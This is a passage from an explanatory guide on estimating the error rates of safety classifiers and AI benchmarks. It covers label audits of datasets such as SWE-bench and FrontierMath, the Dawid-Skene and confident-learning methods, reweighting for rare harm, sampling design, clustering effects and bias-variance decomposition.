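In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a safety judge in which LLM agents argue from policy documents over whether a response is safe and another LLM rules on the argument. They also used it to look for wrong labels in public datasets. Where the system disagreed with the recorded label, people judged the item again, and the label changed only if three auditors agreed. This flipped 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot.

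Requiring three auditors to agree makes each flip more credible. However, Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the ToxicChat flips to a different labelling objective, so these are better described as a change of objective than as labellers' mistakes. Comparisons on the corrected labels also favour the system that chose the items for audit. Every flipped label turns one of its disagreements into an agreement, while any error the system shares with the original labels stays in the data. A rival classifier that gets those items right would still be marked wrong on them.

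Expert labels made from scratch are also uncertain. The same researchers had three annotators label responses to nine kinds of attack under a written safety policy. Their agreement was 0.786 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some wrong labels come from the way a dataset was built. The developers of the Protect safety filter manually audited the text and image datasets they had gathered. *Protect* (2025) reports that many labels came from keyword tagging instead of a reading of the content in context. Such labels are especially likely to produce shared errors, because a classifier trained on them can learn the keywords and then agree with the same crude labels when developers test it. The developers had a "teacher" model propose new labels and checked samples of the proposed changes, but this check does not reveal wrong labels that the teacher accepted.

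*ATBench* (2026) avoids that gap because five reviewers checked the entire benchmark, a set of records of AI agents' actions. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, 4 of them from unsafe to safe. But they changed 165 of the finer labels that describe an unsafe record: 64 on the source of the risk, 67 on how the agent failed and 34 on the kind of harm. A dataset can therefore have reliable verdicts but unreliable finer labels, so the error rate of one should not be assumed for the other. The count of 5 may still be low, because the reviewers belonged to the team that made the benchmark and they revised a label when the record did not adequately support it, which favors keeping the existing label.

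### Audits of automatically graded benchmarks

In coding benchmarks, the grader is usually a set of software tests. A model gets a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if every test passes. The target is whether the change solves the described problem, but the tests can fail a correct change or pass an incorrect one.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this kind, was itself created through an audit in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and selected 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that at least 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems, had flawed tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the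 audited problems, the tests were too strict. For instance, one set of tests would run only if the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct code cause failures, so flawed problems were much more likely to be audited. The audit established about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, whereas applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 problems would give 297.

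The other 362 problems may also have flaws, but probably of a different kind. o3 solved them regularly, so their tests do accept some solutions. Tests that are too lenient make a problem easier to pass, so most of them would be in this group, and an audit of failures is unlikely to find them. Regular passes don't prove that a test is fair either. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model had been trained on the solutions. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, compared with the best published score of 80.9%.

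OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, separately reviewed the same flagged tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%).

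The engineers judged each task before they saw the filter's analysis, which is good practice, but they reviewed only flagged tasks. None of the 286 had "not broken" as its most common label, which could mean either that the filter was very accurate or that the engineers expected to find faults. Mixing in a few dozen unflagged tasks would have helped to separate these explanations and shown how many broken tasks the filter had missed among the other 445.

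Models must have passed some of the broken tasks. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, but the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, and the agents 72.6%. A model with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count, or 7.7% by the agents'. Tests that check too little of the requested feature would explain some of these passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

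*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figure of about 30% is higher, but it also includes tasks with lenient tests, which are broken but solvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was lenient testing, OpenAI's two counts would fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

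Checking a random sample of labels gives too low an error rate if the reviewers miss errors, as happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A program compares a model's answer with a stored one, so a wrong stored answer is a wrong reference label. When the benchmark came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* stated that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. After human review, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that 42% of problems had errors. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

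The benchmark had changed since 2024, so the two rates do not describe exactly the same problems. Still, a rise from 5% to 42% is too large to explain by chance in a random subsample of reasonable size. The most likely explanation is that the first reviewers missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and someone checking a written solution can easily make the same mistake as its author. When a capable model solves the problem from scratch and repeatedly gets a different answer, the reviewer has a specific reason to look again.

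Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Higher scores make sense when the possible answers are long numbers or complicated expressions. A wrong model answer will then almost never match a wrong stored answer, so wrong labels mostly make models lose points for correct work. Correcting labels can also change the ranking. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) cites earlier work on the image collection ImageNet, where correcting the labels would have moved lower-capacity models up the ranking.

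### Cheaper estimates from the labels themselves

If several people have labelled each chat, their patterns of agreement contain information about who is reliable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for extracting it in 1979, with doctors' assessments of patients as their example. It assumes that each labeller has a fixed recall and a fixed specificity, and it estimates these together with the unknown correct verdicts:

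1. Start with a guess for each chat, such as its share of "harmful" votes. A chat with two such votes out of three starts with a probability of harm of 0.67.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were right, and use them to estimate the prevalence of harm and each labeller's recall and specificity. To get one labeller's recall, add up the probabilities of the chats that this labeller flagged and divide by the sum over all the chats.
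3. Recalculate each chat's probability of harm from the votes, giving each vote the weight that the labeller's estimated reliability justifies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step applies Bayes' rule. Suppose estimated prevalence is currently 20%, so the odds of harm before any votes are 0.25. Ana, whose recall is 95% and specificity 98%, flags a chat. She would flag a harmful chat 95% of the time and a harmless one 2% of the time, so the odds are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. Ben (70% recall, 90% specificity) and Cleo (60% and 90%) both let it pass, which multiplies the odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.90 and then by 0.40 ÷ 0.90. The final odds are 1.76, a 64% probability of harm, although the majority vote would be harmless.

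The company can use these probabilities to estimate its classifier's true error rate without any experts. It averages the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong across all the chats, including those where the label and the classifier agree.

The method assumes that labellers err independently of one another among items with the same correct verdict. Hard items violate this assumption because they make several people err at once, and the basic method, unlike Chew and colleagues' model, has no term for an item's difficulty. Suppose three labellers with 80% recall and 95% specificity all pass a harmful chat because none of them knows a piece of slang. The method would put the probability of harm at 0.2%, because it treats their shared ignorance as three independent pieces of evidence that the chat is harmless.

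With three labellers, the data can't show that the assumption has failed. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers, and the method has seven unknowns to fit to them (the prevalence, three recalls and three specificities). Two labellers provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so the method can't work without further assumptions. Four provide fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to check the fit. Adding the classifier as an extra labeller causes a problem if it learned from these people's earlier labels, because it will tend to repeat their mistakes, and the resulting agreement will inflate the method's estimates of reliability.

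Many datasets have only one label per item. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang introduced, works on these datasets by comparing each label with a model's predicted probabilities. The developer first splits the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model scores an item it was trained on. The developer then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average score for that category among the items that carry its label. If chats labelled harmful have an average harm score of 0.80, the threshold for "harmful" is 0.80.

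A chat labelled harmless counts as a suspected label error if its harm score is 0.85, which is above that threshold, but not if its score is 0.40. Counting items this way, and rescaling the counts to match the number of labels in each category, gives an estimate of how often each kind of mislabelling occurs. Using averages as thresholds accounts for a model being generally more confident about one category than another.

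Like Chen and colleagues' bound, the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. It also needs a model whose confident predictions are usually right, which is a strong assumption when a model's accuracy is in question. If the company used its own harm classifier to supply the scores, the method would count the classifier's most confident mistakes as label errors and underestimate its true error. Confidence can also be a poor guide, as it was for the commercial model that Yadav tested. Using a different model would make the comparison less circular. But the company most needs to find the items that the people and the model misread in the same way, and Peters and colleagues warn that this kind of detection misses them.

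Peters and colleagues took another approach to ratings of search results for music, video and apps. They predicted whether a label was wrong mainly from how the annotator had worked, without first predicting the correct label. Experts who had helped write the guidelines had already audited the data, which covered 42,611 tasks by 751 annotators. The annotators' past error rates and experience were among the best predictors, and the time spent on a task also helped. Given one wrong label and one correct label, the model gave the wrong one a higher risk of error 65% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

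That is too weak to decide whether any particular label is wrong, but it can help decide what experts should read first. For the music ratings, Peters and colleagues report that auditors corrected errors 40% more efficiently when they started with the riskiest tasks. Because these predictions rely on more than a second opinion about the text, experts could also use them to find suspicious labels among the agreements. The company would still need to draw some of those chats at random, since the error rate on the riskiest chats can't be used to estimate the rate on the rest.

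## Separating the effect of which items were tested

The audit put the classifier's wrong verdicts at about 178 of the 2,000 test chats, or 8.9%. The company ran the test to learn about its traffic, though, and even a perfectly audited 8.9% can be a poor guide to that. Another 2,000 chats chosen in the same way would have given a slightly different figure. Harm is also twenty times as common in the test as in the traffic, and some kinds of chat that users send may be missing from the test altogether. Collecting more chats from the same source helps with only one of these problems:

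| Problem | Effect of testing ten times as many chats | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: the test has too few chats | The margin of error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 (√10) | More chats |
| Wrong mix: some kinds of chat are too common or too rare | None, except that the figure settles more firmly on the wrong value | Reweighting, if the company knows the mix in its traffic |
| Gap: the test has no chats of some kind | None | Chats of the missing kind |

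Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems. Adding items makes the benchmark more reliable, but it doesn't help when the unreliability comes from raters disagreeing.

### From 20% harmful to 1%

After the audit, the classifier's recall was 88% and its specificity 92%, with 129 false alarms among 1,600 harmless chats. Suppose the company raises the score at which the classifier flags a chat, and 98 test chats that it used to flag now pass. Half of them are harmful, so the change adds 49 missed chats and removes 49 false alarms, and the error on the test is still 8.9%. Recall falls to 75.6% (302 of 399.6 harmful chats, the audit's unrounded estimate), and specificity rises to 95%.

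Of 10,000 chats in real traffic, 100 are harmful. With the new threshold, the classifier misses about 24 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless chats, so about 519 of its verdicts (5.2%) are wrong. It flags about 571 chats in total, of which 76 are harmful, so its precision is 13%.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the test | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Error in traffic | 8.1% | 5.2% |
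| Precision on the test | 73% | 79% |
| Precision in traffic | 9.9% | 13% |

The two thresholds have the same error rate on the test, but in traffic the new one makes about a third fewer errors while missing twice as many harmful chats. Overall error is a poor basis for choosing between them when harm is rare, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 1% of the traffic.

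Weighting the test chats is another way to do the same calculation. Each harmful chat counts as 0.05 of a chat (1% ÷ 20%) and each harmless one as 1.24 (99% ÷ 80%).

Sampling error in specificity affects the reweighted precision more than sampling error in recall does. With 1,600 harmless chats, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 93.9% to 96.1%, which alone moves precision in traffic between 11% and 16%. The interval for recall is wider, from 71% to 80%, but it moves precision only between 12.6% and 13.9%. A company that wants a better estimate of its precision in traffic should therefore test more harmless chats. The enriched sample does reduce the margin of error for recall, which is 4 points instead of the 19 it would be with only the 20 or so harmful chats of a random sample.

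### Whether recall and specificity carry over

Reweighting assumes that the harmful chats in the test are as easy to catch as those in the traffic, and that the harmless ones are as easy to clear. Medical researchers call the failure of this assumption the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to patients near the line between ill and healthy, whom any imperfect test is most likely to misjudge. Where a disease is rarer, a larger share of the people who have it tend to have mild cases, so a test typically has lower recall and higher specificity there.

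Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected hospital patients with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic and finds recall and specificity of 97%. Another study, in the general population, finds recall of 72% and specificity of 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, precision would be 78% by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. Recall and specificity were both too high in the hospital study because it compared clearly ill people with people who had no reason to seem infected. The effect is less regular in real data. In a review they cite of 23 meta-analyses, accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in about a third.

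A company that built its enriched sample from user reports could have the same problem, because people tend to report blatant harm. It can check by splitting the harmful chats into strata, such as blatant and veiled harm, and comparing recall between them. Suppose the classifier flags 255 of 300 blatant chats (85%) and 47 of 100 veiled ones (47%). The overall recall of 75.5% applies only where three-quarters of harmful chats are blatant. If half of the harmful chats in traffic are veiled, recall on traffic is (85% + 47%) ÷ 2, or 66%. Specificity needs the same check among the harmless chats, with strata such as language, length or topic.

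This replaces the original assumption with a weaker one, that recall carries over within each stratum. It also requires knowing the language mix of the *harmful* chats in the traffic. Even if the company's logs record the language of every chat, the company has to find some of the harmful ones to estimate that mix. The estimate can also go out of date, because the process producing the data may change after a model is trained, as Gruber and colleagues warn.

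### Cases the test leaves out

Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of chat that is missing from the test. Suppose 5% of the harmful chats in traffic are in Polish and the test has no Polish chats. Recall on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. If recall on the rest is 75.6%, overall recall lies between 71.8% and 76.8%, and adding more chats in other languages will not narrow that range. This calculation shows whether the gap in the test is large enough to matter. Here the company might accept the uncertainty in overall recall, but probably not in recall for its Polish users.

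The conditions of a test can also leave gaps in what it covers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes running the same safety prompts repeatedly in different modalities, with and without search. A benchmark run in only one of those settings provides no data on the others, however many prompts it contains.

Analysts sometimes create a gap themselves by dropping the hard cases. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimates what share of 31,132 "skills", packages that extend what AI agents can do, have security vulnerabilities. Its estimate of 26.1% excludes skills that the classifier scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Reviewers read 50 of these and found 22 vulnerable, and experts disagreed about another 9. Excluding such skills therefore makes the estimate too low, unless errors elsewhere cancel the effect.

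### When only flagged chats have labels

Reviewers often see only what a classifier has flagged. In 100,000 chats of the company's traffic, the classifier would flag about 5,706, of which 756 are harmful. By labeling a random 500 of the flagged chats, reviewers would estimate precision at 13%, give or take 3 points. They could not estimate recall from those labels, because recall also depends on how many of the 94,294 unflagged chats are harmful. Recall is 75.6% if 244 of them are harmful and 27% if 2,000 are, but the labels on the flagged chats would look the same in both cases.

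The same limit applies to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), an audit of how many people appear in both the training and test photographs of face-recognition systems. Reviewers checked flagged matches from six bands of similarity score and checked more in the two bands nearest the cut-off, where they expected most mistakes. Weighting each band's confirmed share by the band's size gives a sound estimate of precision. Multiplying that by the share of people flagged gives the audit's estimate of the overlap, which includes only overlaps that the similarity score detected.

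The remedy is to label a random sample of unflagged chats as well, and the sample has to be large when harm is rare. Only 0.26% of the company's unflagged chats are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three. If reviewers found three, the 95% interval for missed chats among all 94,294 unflagged chats would be 58 to 827, and recall could be anywhere from 48% to 93%. If they found none, the missed share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, and recall as low as 73%.

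A planner can set the sample size by deciding how many harmful chats the sample should contain. The relative standard error of the estimated number missed is about 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of harmful chats found. Reducing this error to 20% requires finding 25 harmful chats, which means reading about 9,700 chats if 0.26% are harmful. The resulting range for recall would still be about 69% to 84%. Each apparent miss also needs a second reading, as in the audit, because mislabeling one in 500 harmless chats as harmful would add about 190 false misses to the 244 real ones.

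*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) reports such a check on police cases. Annotators read 200 of the 4,964 cases that a model, but not the police, had marked as hate crimes, and found 104 hate crimes. This implies that the police had missed about 2,600 hate crimes in this group. The annotators also read 200 of the 1,458,798 cases that neither had marked, favouring those with higher predicted probabilities, and found no hate crimes.

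Finding no hate crimes in a simple random sample of 200 would still be consistent with as many as about 22,000 of them. Favouring suspicious cases gives more information about those cases, but a case with a score near zero had almost no chance of selection. The model's reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.80 ± 0.02. That narrow margin depends heavily on the model being right about the cases it scored lowest.

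### Choosing what to read by score

As in the audit, the company can read fewer chats by sampling more often from those the classifier nearly flagged, then weighting each sampled chat by the inverse of its chance of selection. This method, *probability sampling*, requires every chat to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Each chat then counts exactly once on average, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate, but it can raise or lower the variance.

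Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged chats have scores just below the threshold and contain 184 of the 244 missed harmful chats. The other 89,294 contain 60. The company can afford to read 1,000:

| Chats read near the threshold | Chats read elsewhere | Standard deviation of the estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 947 (a typical simple random sample) | 151 |
| 300 | 700 | 103 |
| 900 | 100 | 234 |

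Reading 300 and 700 chats gives the precision of a simple random sample of about 2,200. Reading 900 and 100 is worse than not using the scores. Each of those 100 chats represents 893, so a single harmful one adds 893 to the estimate, when the true total is 244. In about 94% of samples, none of the 100 would be harmful, and the estimate would omit the 60 harmful chats in that group.

The statistician Leslie Kish's *effective sample size* is a common warning sign for this. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, so equal weights give the actual sample size. It is 775 for the 300-and-700 plan and 111 for the 900-and-100 plan. The 300-and-700 plan is still more precise than 1,000 random chats, because Kish's figure measures only how unequal the weights are and does not count the precision gained by reading more chats where harm is concentrated.

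Pinterest's daily measurements show the same tradeoff. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate what share of views on the platform go to content that breaks a policy. They select items with a chance proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + ε)

where γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items and the small constant ε keeps every item in play. They counted views because an item that a million people saw matters more to them than one nobody saw. A company has to make that choice before it can say what its sample represents.

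In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the intervals 46% narrower. At γ = 2 they were about another 15% narrower, even though Kish's figure fell to 8% of the sample. At γ = 4 they were 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. A poor score therefore makes the estimates less precise without biasing them, so the method is fairly safe even for classifiers whose confidence is unreliable.

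Combining score-based selection with fixed strata can also limit the damage from a poor score, because each part of the traffic then gets a set share of the labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on six datasets. With 50 labels from breast-cancer data, score-based selection alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination matched random sampling with 1.65 times as many labels. With 100 labels from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the combination matched random sampling with nearly nine times as many. On another digit dataset, however, score-based selection alone did better, matching random sampling with 3.4 times as many labels, compared with 2.2 times for the combination.

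The best division of labels among strata depends on how much the errors vary within each one, which nobody knows before labelling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro therefore divide the labels in proportion to each stratum's size. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which builds its strata from an LLM judge's confidence, also describes giving more labels to strata where the judge's output suggests more uncertainty. A small pilot sample would be a more reliable guide to how much the errors vary than the judge's output.

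How much stratifying helps also depends on the measure being estimated. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation with ten bands of predicted probability, in which stratifying cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014 but the spread of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036.

### Several chats from one user

The margins of error so far treat every chat as a separate piece of evidence. If one user sends four chats in the same slang, the classifier may misread all four for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one would.

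Let ρ be the correlation between errors on two chats from the same user, and let each user contribute *m* chats. The variance of the sum of a user's errors contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent chats, the total is larger by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the 2,000 test chats came from 500 users, four each, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1.9, so the test is as precise as one with about 1,050 independent chats. The margin on the 8.9% error rate grows from 1.2 points to 1.7. Taking 20 chats from each user would mean reading 10,000 chats, but the test would be only as precise as one with about 1,490 independent chats. More chats from those 500 users could never raise that number above 500 ÷ 0.3, or about 1,667, but adding new users would keep raising it.

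Benchmarks have the same problem when they ask several questions about one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for these clusters. Squaring the ratios gives the design effects:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
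| MGSM (maths, several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | 2,890 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but supports a more precise estimate. Each RACE-H text has only about three questions, compared with sixteen for DROP, and the formula implies that answers to questions about the same text are also less alike (ρ is roughly 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.5 for DROP).

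Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for the adjustment depends on the sampling or experimental design, and that correlated outcomes alone do not determine it. A company that picks 500 users and then takes four chats from each needs the adjustment, but one that draws 2,000 individual chats at random from all its traffic does not need it to describe that traffic, even if a few users appear twice.

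The adjustment needs plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars, including those adjusted for clusters, fail on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It also considers a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy. Clusters may also be hard to see. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found dependence among its items, so the number of items overstates the amount of evidence.

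### The tested items and the items they stand for

If the company's classifier always gives the same verdict on the same chat, its error on these 2,000 chats has no sampling uncertainty. The choice of chats adds uncertainty only when the company uses the result to describe other chats. This distinction underlies the statistics in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance across the wider population of similar questions.

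Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but need different margins of error. The usual margin, based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST analysed 22 LLMs on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, one model did better on this test, but the evidence does not show that it would do better on another test of the same kind.

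NIST also used a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each LLM's ability. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. With any of these methods, researchers still have to define the wider population of questions. Few benchmarks consist of questions drawn at random from a list, and Miller calls the population behind a benchmark hypothetical and unseen. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for kinds of questions that the benchmark's writers never considered.

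LLM graders add another source of noise, because the same grader can give different verdicts on the same item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between items of the average score + average variance of repeated answers to one item

Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. The variance between items is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance between repeated answers to the same item averages 0.17 (the mean of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5), for a total of 0.21. On 500 items, one run has a standard error of 2.0 points and the average of ten runs has 1.1. Even unlimited runs would leave 0.9, because they don't change which items are in the test. One run on 5,000 items takes as many gradings as ten runs on 500 and would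 reduce the standard error to 0.6 points, but someone would have to label 4,500 more items.

Wang measured the noise from the choice of items and the noise from repeated answers in the difference between two models that answer the same questions. Pairing the models' results by question removes much of the item noise because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. Most of the remaining noise usually came from repeated answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Pairing can't remove item noise from a single model's score, so repeated runs may improve that score's precision much less.

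Running a benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the scores leaves out item noise, since the questions are the same each time. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random an LLM's answers are, makes repeated runs agree more but doesn't necessarily make the score more reliable. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Repeating runs with the same prompt and judge also leaves out the variation that comes from changing either. Wang measured noise only on tests whose questions have correct answers and didn't account for clusters of questions that share a text, so item noise on tests with such clusters is probably larger than the measurements suggest.

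## Finding what limits a trained classifier

The invented company can use better sampling to measure how often its classifier errs in real traffic, but that won't make the classifier more accurate. To reduce the 178 or so wrong verdicts on its 2,000 test chats, the company has to find their causes. It may have trained the classifier on too few chats, or on chats with wrong labels. The model may be too weak for the task, its input may leave out part of the conversation, or the threshold for flagging a chat may be too high or too low. These problems need different remedies, since more training data, for example, won't correct a badly set threshold.

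### Bias, variance and noise in yes-or-no verdicts

Imagine that the company trains its classifier many times, each time on a different set of chats of the same size. The versions will agree about most test chats and disagree about some. A widely used way to divide up their average error dates from 2000, when Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, defined these quantities for a single item:

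- The *optimal prediction* is the verdict most likely to be correct, given what the classifier can see of the item.
- The *main prediction* is the verdict that most versions give.
- The *bias*, B, is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction and 0 if they are the same.
- The *variance*, V, is the share of versions that depart from the main prediction.
- The *noise*, N, is the probability that even the optimal prediction is wrong.

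Noise arises when items that look the same to the classifier have different correct verdicts. If the target is the label a randomly drawn person gives, the noise is on average at least as large as the ambiguity floor.

Without noise, the error on a chat is the share of versions that get it wrong. If most versions are right, that share is V. If most are wrong, only the versions that disagree with the majority are right, so the share is 1 − V. The error is therefore B + V when the main prediction is right and B − V when it is wrong. Variance reduces the error when the majority is wrong, which is why bias and variance did not add up to the error for the harmful chat, described earlier, that 60% of versions let pass.

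To add noise, let *q* be the share of versions that give the optimal prediction. A version is wrong if it gives the optimal prediction when that is wrong, or the other verdict when the optimal prediction is right:

error = *q*N + (1 − *q*)(1 − N) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)N

The first term, 1 − *q*, is the combination of bias and variance just described. The noise adds its full amount to the error only if every version gives the optimal prediction. If most versions don't, 2*q* − 1 is negative and noise lowers the error, because the correct verdict sometimes matches their prediction instead of the optimal one.

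Suppose the company trains 100 versions and compares them with the audited verdicts, treating those as free of noise (these numbers are invented too):

| | Test chats | Wrong verdicts by an average version |
|---|---|---|
| Main prediction right | 1,852 | 60 |
| Main prediction wrong | 148 | 118 |
| Total | 2,000 | 178 |

The average bias is 148 ÷ 2,000, or 7.4%. Variance adds 60 wrong verdicts (3.0 points) where the majority is right and removes 30 (1.5 points) where it is wrong, so the error is 7.4 + 3.0 − 1.5 = 8.9%. If the company ran all 100 versions and took a majority vote, it would correct those 60 verdicts but get the other 30 wrong, and its error would fall to 7.4%.

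Adding the average bias to the average variance (4.5%) would give 11.9%, which is too high. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which applies the decomposition to AI models' answers, calls this mismatch a major drawback. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a longer version of Domingos's paper, also covers tasks with more than two possible verdicts. Variance helps less on those tasks, because a version that disagrees with a wrong majority may choose another wrong verdict.

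*Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (Kohavi and Wolpert, 1996) gives a rival definition in which variance never subtracts from the error, but even the best possible classifier can have some bias. If 60% of identical-looking chats are harmful, the best possible classifier flags them all and is wrong 40% of the time, and this definition assigns 16 of those 40 percentage points to bias. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* confirms that no definition is universally accepted for yes-or-no errors, so a figure for bias or variance means little without its definition.

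### Measuring variance by retraining

Most developers don't have 100 separate training sets, but they can imitate them with the *bootstrap*. They draw *n* rows at random from the *n* training rows, putting each row back after drawing it, and train a version of the classifier on the result. They repeat this perhaps 100 times and run every version on the same test items. Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so the versions tend to be a little weaker than the classifier in use, and the method may overstate that classifier's variance.

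Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the rows, and a number called the *seed* controls them. Developers can measure the seed's effect by retraining on the same rows with new seeds. If changing the seed alone produces most of the disagreement, a vote among several versions may be a cheaper remedy than new labels.

The overall error rate can hide variance between training runs. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model called Laya four times on the same rows with different seeds. Laya reads a text and picks one of several named options. The four versions' accuracies were all between 86.8% and 86.9%, but pairs of versions gave different answers on an average of 9.5% of the test items.

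Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured such disagreement for each item by the probability that two versions agree, which they call *self-consistency*. If B₁ of B versions flag an item and B₀ do not, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is the probability that two versions of a model, chosen at random, make the same prediction for a given person. If 100 versions split 80 to 20, self-consistency is 0.68, and if they split evenly, it is about 0.5. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 versions of a model on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which version was used.

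The company can calculate self-consistency on unlabelled traffic because the formula doesn't use the correct verdict. But a high value doesn't show that the verdict is right, since all the versions may make the same mistake. The main prediction is also unstable when the versions are almost evenly split. If 52 of 100 versions flag a chat, another 100 could easily produce the opposite majority, which would change the chat's bias from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

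### Learning curves

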